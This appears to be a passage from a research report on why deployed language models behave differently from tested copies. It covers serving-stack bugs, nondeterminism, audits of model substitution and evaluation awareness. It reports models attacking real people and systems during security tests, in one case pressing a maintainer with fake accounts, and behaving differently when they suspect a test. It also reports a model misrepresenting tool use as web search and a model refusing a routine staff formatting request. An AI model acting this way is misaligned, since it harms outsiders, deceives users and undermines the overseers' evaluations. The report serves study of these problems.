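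A canary release has a similar weakness, because it helps only if somebody can tell that the canary group is getting worse answers. It also tests one change at a time, but the misrouting became serious only when Anthropic changed the load balancing more than three weeks after introducing the error. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, and the company did not immediately connect them with this routine change. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

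According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the software engineer Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small part of a program against a known right answer. His criticism is fair for the token selection fault, because the right answer is easy to calculate by an exact method, and Anthropic's demonstration of the fault gave correct results on an ordinary processor. But a unit test would have needed the right batch size and perhaps the right neighbouring operations to catch that fault, and it could not have found the routing error.

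Anthropic's most important change was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The test requests go through the same routing and compiled code as users' requests, under the same load, so they can expose faults that a separate test server doesn't have. The company also developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions. It needed these just as much, because running a noisy benchmark in production doesn't reduce the noise.

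### Later incidents

Six weeks later OpenAI published the results of a similar investigation, after users complained about its programming tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports no single large fault. The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. A bug in how the system restricted the choice of tokens had made the model switch languages mid-answer in under 0.25 per cent of sessions. (OpenAI has traced another error to a mismatched sampling pipeline.) During the investigation all OpenAI employees moved to the same set-up as outside customers, so that their own experience of Codex would be evidence of what customers experienced.

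Anthropic had further problems in March and April 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that they did not affect how the model itself was served. One change to the software lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another added an instruction to keep answers short. That instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop.

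The most instructive of the three faults affected Claude's memory. To save money, Claude Code was supposed to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning at every later turn, so Claude lost the reasons for its earlier choices. A tester who started a fresh session would not have seen this, just as JPL's testbeds did not show the effect of Spirit's old files. Anthropic's staff were also using a version with an internal experiment that made the fault harder to reproduce, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions even when they tested the public version. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers get.

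### Why identical requests get different answers

Even without a fault, two runs of the same model can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The temperature was set to zero, which should remove all chance from the choice of tokens, but the model gave 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times.

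All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each new token depends on those before it, so a small difference like this can change the rest of the answer.

The differences start with rounding. On a calculator that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model adds up enormous numbers of values, and the order of addition affects the last digits of the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) explains that when two tokens are almost equally probable, those digits can determine which one the model picks.

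Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order varies mainly because the batch size varies. When a server has many requests to process, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish, but when it has few, the software splits each sum among several cores to keep them busy and then combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. Many engineers had assumed the main cause was that a chip's many cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

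So the server may be deterministic, but other users' requests are part of its input. In the opening section's notation, they belong to *x*, and no individual user can see or repeat them. An identical copy that handles one request at a time in a laboratory tests only one of the ways the busy server does its calculations.

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new operations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a version for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, with a slowdown of about 34 per cent. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*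 (2026) states that such methods still tie the results to one type of chip, and proposes arithmetic that gives identical results on different types.

Whether the variation matters depends on the task. Both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true, but Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found much larger effects when they ran the same weights on the same hardware with different serving programs, always at temperature zero and with one request per batch. On a set of school mathematics problems, one small reasoning model scored 78.5 per cent with the reference program and 61.9 per cent with Ollama. Three of the other programs came within a quarter of a point of the reference, so a gap that large is not inevitable. The researchers attribute such gaps partly to differing default settings, which engineers can correct, and partly to accumulated rounding.

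The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safeguards also varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. If a developer tests a model's safety on one program and serves it on another, the deployed model may therefore behave differently from the one tested.

### Testing whether two served models are the same

If unaltered copies of a model give different answers, comparing one answer from each proves little. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared many answers statistically to check whether companies selling access to a model were serving the one they named. A company can save money by, for example, storing the model's weights with fewer bits, which may make the answers worse.

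The test works as follows:

1. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy and to the company's service.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character.
3. The tester averages these counts over pairs from the trusted copy (*a*), pairs from the service (*b*) and mixed pairs with one answer from each (*c*).
4. The distance between the two is *a* + *b* − 2*c*. If they serve the same model, mixed pairs should be as similar as the others, and the distance should be close to zero.
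5. To see how large a distance chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups and recalculate many times. If the real distance is larger than 99 per cent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the models differ.

For example, if two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average and two answers from different sources agree at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

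In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a real difference 77 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 failed. Some differed more from Meta's weights than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models and found several whose answers differed from the official ones. They warn that passing does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A dishonest company might also recognise the unusual repetition of prompts and send them to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test. To make this harder, Zhu, Ye and colleagues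 (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one answer to each prompt and uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

Another difficulty is that honest companies choose different temperatures and other settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) first estimates the temperature that best fits a whole set of answers, then counts the answers that the named model would still be very unlikely to give. The method kept false alarms below 7 per cent on 26 honest services. When a service secretly used another model to answer a tenth of 200 requests, the method caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never caught it in the set-ups where the researchers compared them. But when the answers were long, API-TAIL almost never detected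 one substitute, the previous release of the same model served from its developer's own platform.

Someone who has the weights and knows the random numbers used in sampling can check much more closely. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed a service's answer into a trusted copy and see which token the copy would have chosen at each point. With the same random numbers, more than 98 per cent of tokens match, so unusual disagreements stand out. The researchers simulated a fault that, for 1 per cent of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random from the few most likely. They detected it easily on a small Llama model. On a larger model, they could not distinguish the mildest version from harmless differences between types of chip by averaging the scores, but they could detect it by giving more weight to rare, large disagreements or by using matching hardware.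 A company could run this check on its own servers, but outsiders can't run it on Claude because Anthropic does not release the weights.

All these tests can detect a difference only if the tester's prompts trigger it. In June 2026, Anthropic limited how its Fable 5 model answered some requests about language-model research, without telling users. According to Infobae's *“Claude no sabotea el trabajo”, asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), the aim was to stop people using Fable 5 to develop other AI models. The company withdrew the hidden limits after two days and admitted that it should have told users. A test that used only passages from Wikipedia could have compared Fable 5 with and without those limits thousands of times and found no difference.

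## Language models that can tell a test from real use, 2026

A tester's prompts can fail to trigger the behaviour that matters, and they can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognise the emissions test, but language models learn a similar ability in training. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model acts on it.

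If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an exact copy of it will do better in the laboratory than the deployed model does with its users, even when the weights and the serving stack are identical. In the notation of the opening section, the difference is in *x*, which for the copy includes signs of a test.

### A simulated AI company

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, met this problem when it tried to find out whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. All four date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models.

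In each scenario, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company, changing, improving or monitoring the behaviour of an AI model, which may be the assistant itself. For instance, it might have to write training examples that make another model less inclined to protect itself. An assistant that objected to this could do the work badly on purpose. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the assistant was working on itself, and whether a user was present.

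A second language model, the evaluator, writes the user's messages and makes up the result of every command the assistant runs. Without guidance, an evaluator can invent suspiciously convenient tools or give results that look fake. The institute therefore studied the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and gave its simulated assistant similar instructions and tools.

The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample of them and judged every one a false alarm. This result would mean little if the models had behaved well because they recognised the test, so the researchers also measured how easily the models could recognise it.

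### Cues in the task and cues in the surroundings

A request to weaken a model's instinct for self-preservation may look like a test wherever it comes from. A request to fix a spreadsheet looks ordinary, but the model may still become suspicious if the files it opens seem made up. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of the surroundings, the institute used logs of its own staff's work with Claude Code. It summarised each real task and had the evaluator stage it again in the simulation. This gave three sets of transcripts:

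| Transcripts | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sessions | Real | Real |
| Staff tasks, staged again | Real | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | Invented | Simulated |

The researchers then showed the three Claude models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. When both transcripts contained real tasks, so that only the surroundings could reveal which was the test, the early Opus 4.5 was right 62 per cent of the time and the other two did worse than guessing. The institute's simulation was also more convincing than the standard version of Petri, the tool it was based on. Sonnet 4.5 picked the standard version as more test-like 74 per cent of the time.

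All three models found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than the staff sessions. Since the simulated surroundings had shown little sign of being simulated, the cue must have come mainly from the tasks. The models' explanations support this, because they often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was.

The institute also counted how often the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test during the sabotage scenarios. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1 per cent. With reasoning off, the figures were 26.5 and 12.7 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. Models that did mention a test often went on to treat the scenario as real.

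### Asking the model

Two of the institute's researchers later worked on a general benchmark for this ability. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge them as follows:

1. The model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, for example whether its purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance.
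2. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. If four answers out of five do, it scores 0.8.
3. The researchers calculate how often a transcript from a test scores higher than one from real use.

The last figure is the AUROC, a standard measure of how well scores separate two groups. Suppose three transcripts from tests score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two from real use score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each test transcript with each one from real use gives six pairs. The test transcript scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

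The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 among Anthropic's models and from 0.78 to 0.83 among OpenAI's.

These scores depend on how the researchers question the models. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, and using the same set for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models. GPT-5.4's answers varied even more from question to question. On two benchmarks of realistic professional and programming work, it almost always answered "test" when asked where the transcript came from, and almost never when asked about the motive behind the transcript. Both answers make sense, because the tasks are practical ones that somebody has put into a benchmark.

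The writing style of the model in the transcript also affects the scores. Li and colleagues had six models judge how test-like one another's real sessions seemed, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like. Overall, which model wrote the transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none.

This could have affected the institute's earlier comparison, because Sonnet 4.5 had written all the staff sessions, while each judge had written its own simulated ones. For the two Opus models, a difference in style might have hidden a difference in surroundings. But Sonnet 4.5 had written both the staff sessions and the simulated ones it judged, and it couldn't tell them apart either.

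Asking a model about tests may itself make it suspicious. If this raises every transcript's score equally, the order stays the same and the AUROC doesn't change, but scores for ambiguous transcripts may rise more than scores for clear ones. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, an assumption that Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking afterwards does not reveal whether the model recognised the test while it was working. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

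### Reading the reasoning and the internal activity

A researcher can instead search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, as the institute did. This shows what came up while the model was working but misses anything it did not write down. The method therefore tends to undercount suspicion, while asking the model tends to overcount it.

The remaining method is to examine the numbers inside the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared these numbers with what models write, using six models whose weights anyone can download. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers took 16 pairs of short prompts from an earlier study, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each layer, they subtracted the evaluator list from the user list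 and averaged the differences over the 16 pairs to get a direction, *v*. If a new prompt produces the list *a*, its score is *a* · *v*. A low score means the model represents the prompt as test-like.

In every model, the score at the best layer distinguished an honesty benchmark's questions from ordinary users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. But when each model answered 1,000 of the benchmark's questions three times, at least 93.9 per cent of its outputs contained no hint that the questions might be a test.

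The internal score also did not predict which outputs would express suspicion. The correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, stayed below 0.19. This is partly because such outputs are rare. When only 6 per cent of outputs express suspicion, even an internal score that predicted every one of them would have a correlation of only about 0.4. But for four of the six models, the correlation was no better than that of a randomly chosen direction, so rarity does not fully explain the low figures.

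The direction can still affect what a model writes. When the researchers pushed the internal activity of four models towards the evaluator side, the models wrote more about tests. The average rating for expressed suspicion rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model.

The three methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A model may be able to answer a question about tests that it would never have raised itself. It may write that it might be in a test and then dismiss the idea. Its layers may also contain information that doesn't affect its answer.

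The developers of the Olmo 3 models publish versions from several stages of training, which let Heidari and colleagues also find roughly when the distinction appears. The distinction was already present in the version that had only learned to predict text, and it became clearer when the developers trained that version on examples of good answers.

### Weakly related abilities

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same models scored highest on every measure of awareness. They ran eight experiments on up to 37 downloadable models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. When asked to classify transcripts, 24 models did better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making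 a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

Some of this ability was sensitivity to format. Benchmark questions tend to look alike, with formal wording and multiple-choice answers. The researchers therefore used 5,733 prompts in which test questions could appear in casual language and real requests could look like benchmark questions. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, one of the better models, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing, because it labeled almost anything in benchmark format a test. The internal scores in Heidari and colleagues' study may have a similar weakness, since honesty questions and users' messages also differ in format.

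Another experiment had the opposite result. Rewording a set of questions about whether the model was under its developers' oversight cut Gemma's accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent. A classifier that read the model's internal activity could still separate the two kinds of question almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the information was still present in the model even though rewording had disrupted its answers.

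The researchers then compared six measures across the models, and only one of the 15 possible pairs had a statistically significant correlation. Models that were good at classifying ordinary transcripts were not noticeably better at recognising tests regardless of format, and their internal signals were not noticeably stronger. Noise may explain some of this, because many of the models scored close to chance. Still, a developer who reports that a model has low evaluation awareness needs to name the measure, since the same model could score high on another.

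The exception was a strong negative correlation of −0.79. The models that were best at recognising tests changed their responses to harmful requests the least when the researchers reframed those requests, although one might have expected them to change more. The correlation doesn't show that recognising tests makes a model more consistent, but it is a reason not to use that ability as a measure of how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested.

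### What models do when they suspect a test

A tester can find out whether knowing about a test changes a model's behaviour by announcing the test to some copies of the model and not to others. *HarvestBench* (2026) did this in a game where an AI agent can pay to avoid killing animals. Claude Sonnet 5 killed them 19 per cent of the time under the normal instructions, but 10 per cent when the instructions said that this was an evaluation and that someone was recording its actions. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour did not change significantly. The experiment can't show which of the two statements Sonnet 5 responded to.

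Observing suspicion that arises on its own gives weaker evidence. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or obvious hazards may have made it both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion does not always help. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing to pour a liquid might be the correct response in a test, decided that the evaluators probably wanted it poured, and went ahead.

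Nayan and colleagues tried different introductions to 200 harmful requests on 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18 per cent of the plain requests. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer reduced this to 13.2 per cent, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2 per cent. The models apparently became more careful whenever the introduction suggested that the answer would matter, whether to a grader or in the real world.

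The researchers directly changed the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing it towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. At least in this model, recognising a test led to worse behaviour, perhaps because requests in a test have no real victims.

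### Real people taken for characters in an exercise

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The model was right that it was being tested, but it mistakenly treated its targets as part of the exercise, calling them "personas" in its reasoning.

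The obvious explanation is that Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known its targets were real. To check this, the institute recreated the situation with simulated responses, so that nobody could be harmed. Just before the attack, the researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let some copies of the model continue the task and asked other copies about it.

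After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But the copies that continued the task kept attacking, including all 25 that had the full 16 additions. Someone relying only on the model's answers would therefore have predicted its behaviour wrongly. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", three out of 25 copies still attacked.

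Anthropic had to revise its account of similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The company concluded that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It thought the environment was staged partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

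In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue the task.

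An unreleased research model fits the original explanation better. It attacked a company's system while treating the system as part of the exercise, and stopped when it realised the system was real. But when Anthropic reran the incident from earlier points, the model usually continued its attack. So mistakenly believing that it is in a simulation may contribute to a model's harmful behaviour, but none of these incidents shows that this was the main cause.

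### Two kinds of suspicion

A model can suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is judging its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish these two suspicions because they can distort a test in opposite directions. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would in real use, while one that thinks someone is checking its behaviour may behave better.

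The institute ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each of which gave them an opportunity to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. However, in some cases it attacked a target it had earlier described as likely to be real, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026).

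Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, with rates of 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs. The institute therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but this is less reassuring because in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles to an attack rather than the harm the attack would do.

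### When awareness distorts a test

A model's awareness of testing distorts a result only if the model suspects a test more often in the laboratory than in real use, and behaves differently when it does. Let *p* be the share of test cases in which it suspects a test, and *q* the share of real cases in which it does. Let *b* be its rate of bad behaviour when it suspects a test, and *n* the rate when it doesn't. If *b* and *n* are the same in the laboratory and in real use, the test will understate the real rate of bad behaviour by (*p* − *q*) × (*n* − *b*).

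Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and 10 per cent when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 30 per cent of test cases and 5 per cent of real ones. It will then misbehave in 7.6 per cent of test cases and 9.6 per cent of real ones. The test understates the real rate by 2 percentage points, which is the difference in how often the model is suspicious (0.25) multiplied by the difference suspicion makes to its misbehaviour (8 points). If suspicion made the model behave worse, the test would overstate the real rate.

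The error disappears if either difference is zero. A model that can tell every test from real use but never acts on it will give accurate results. A model that behaves better whenever it suspects a test will also give accurate results, provided that it is suspicious equally often in real use.

Souly and colleagues use this last point to defend their sabotage scenarios. The tasks look like tests, but they would look just as suspicious to a model that received them from a real AI company. If the same mix of tasks occurs in real use, *p* equals *q*, and the models' suspicion is part of the behaviour that the institute wants to measure. On this view, a tester should remove cues in the surroundings, because real users' requests lack them, but keep the cues in the task itself.

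A little evidence suggests that the scenarios reflect real use. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research in the simulation, for example because they objected to its aims. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request from the institute's staff to format the descriptions of these scenarios. It objected to assisting with research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities.

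The defence depends on how often such tasks arouse suspicion in real use, and the institute's logs can't be used to determine this because they contain ordinary staff work. Companies probably do not yet give models many of the tasks that worry evaluators most, so there may be no real cases to compare. Where real cases exist, a company can measure suspicion in both tests and real use, as OpenAI did for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

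Even if suspicion is equally common in both settings, the test can miss a rare exception. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it. Suppose it becomes that confident in one real session out of 1,000, after weeks of work with colleagues and files that no simulation could imitate. Average suspicion would be almost the same in tests and in use, but the tests would include none of the sessions in which the model does harm.

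Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss, even when the model has written that nothing around it is real, because models also write this in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI, which found signs of it in 0.76 per cent of its own staff's traffic, and Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was attacking were not real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault in the model, whether or not its reasoning mentions a simulation.

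## OpenAI's replay of real conversations, 2026: measuring the gap between copy and deployed model

A company can test a new model on conversations its users have already had, instead of inventing scenarios and trying to make them look real. In a *replay*, testers give a system recorded inputs from real use and let it produce its own response. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with the GPT-5 series and reported the results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared their forecasts with what the models did after release, which let them measure how far the copy's behaviour differed from the deployed model's and trace some of the difference to its causes.

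Replay avoids two weaknesses of ordinary tests. Testers can give the new model the full history of a chat because it is only text, whereas JPL could not copy Spirit's files to a testbed during the emergency. Each kind of situation also occurs about as often in a random sample of conversations as it does in deployment.

### From conversation to forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Testers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest, including the model's reply.
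2. The candidate model, which the company has not yet released, writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the testers write instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply is an example of it. They then freeze the instructions. If the grader flags 12 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
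5. After release, the testers run the same graders on the model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model hadn't.

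The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, OpenAI employees, programming sessions in Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so their forecasts are for ordinary chat.

Each replay also covers only one reply. If the new model answers differently from the old one, a real user might write a different next message, which the recording doesn't contain. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

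Using the same graders before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies, both the forecast and the rate measured in production are halved, and the two still agree. Several of the dishonesty graders depend on the model's written reasoning, so they could get worse if future models show less of it.

The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team therefore made its final forecasts without knowing the results, but not strictly in advance. The forecasts for earlier models were entirely retrospective.

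### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay software treats the model differently from the live service, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

- **Forecast:** GPT-5.4 answers conversations that users had with GPT-5.2.
- **Same-model replay:** GPT-5.4 answers conversations from its own deployment.
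- **Production rate:** the graders check the replies that GPT-5.4 actually gave its users.

| Error | Rates compared | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Environment error | Same-model replay and production | The surroundings |
| Conversation error | Forecast and same-model replay | The conversations |
| Full error | Forecast and production | Both |

Each error is the larger of the forecast and true rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of half the true rate and one of twice the true rate both have an error of 2.

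The same-model replay is a twin test in the sense of the opening section. The model and everything the user wrote are the same. The remaining differences are mostly in the surroundings, such as the software that generates the replies and the tools the model can use. Chance also affects the results. GPT-5.4's production rate for unsafe answers about self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, or about 26 cases in the 700,000 conversations from its deployment. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about five.

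The two component errors combine by multiplication:

forecast ÷ production = (forecast ÷ same-model replay) × (same-model replay ÷ production)

They can therefore cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lies in 30 of every 100,000 replies in production. The replay software halves this, so the same-model replay gives 15. But the older conversations produce twice as many lies as current ones, so the forecast is 30, which matches the true rate. A company that checked only the full error would think its replay was perfect. If the next batch of old conversations produced half as many lies as current ones, the forecast would be 7.5, a quarter of the true rate, although the software had not changed.

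For GPT-5.4, the surroundings caused most of the largest errors. If the test had reproduced them perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers found this surprising because a new model might well change what people ask. The result is also encouraging, because engineers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will write.

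The conversation error may shrink if testers use only the latest conversations. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model with the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused all the variation. Whatever the cause, even a perfect copy tested on January's conversations could give the wrong rate for March.

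### A forecast 21 times too low

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the production rate was 35.2. In 700,000 replies, that would be about 246 cases instead of about 12.

The production rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0. The forecast was far enough below this figure to suggest that calculator hacking would become much rarer, but its rate more than tripled.

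No conversation error was larger than about 2.5, so the environment error must have been at least 21 ÷ 2.5, or about 8. Even if OpenAI had replayed GPT-5.4 on exactly the conversations it went on to have, it would have found at most about an eighth of the calculator hacking that users got. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because their replay generated answers with different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking is the misuse of a tool, so it could easily depend on how the software presents that tool.

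Anthropic's evaluations of Claude had missed faults in its serving stack for a similar reason. OpenAI's researchers knew how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred in production, so they could measure the gap between the copy and the deployed model and tell that differences in users were not its main cause.

Replay was more useful for discovering calculator hacking than for predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their audit would have caught it before that model's release, even though the replayed conversations came from an older model that didn't do it. They describe this as limited evidence that the audit would find something new, because they already knew about the behaviour and it was fairly common.

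### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the last one.

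Replay was much better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. The prompts cover only nine kinds of forbidden content. Across three releases, the rate of one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 a total of 13 times. Replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92 per cent), compared with seven (54 per cent) for the challenging prompts.

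That comparison slightly understates how well the prompts did. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change at any of the three releases, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. Excluding extremism, the prompts were right seven times out of ten and replay nine times. But the perfect scores were also a weakness of the prompts, since a test that no model fails can't show which model is worse.

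Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any method that reproduces this pattern will get a high correlation. GPT-5.4, for example, concealed uncertainty in 247 of every 100,000 replies but produced extremist content in fewer than five. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

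The formal comparison with GPT-5.2's rates was also close. Replay was nearer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The score penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed number of cases, so errors on common kinds of misbehaviour count most. Three categories largely determined the result:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 production | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 production |
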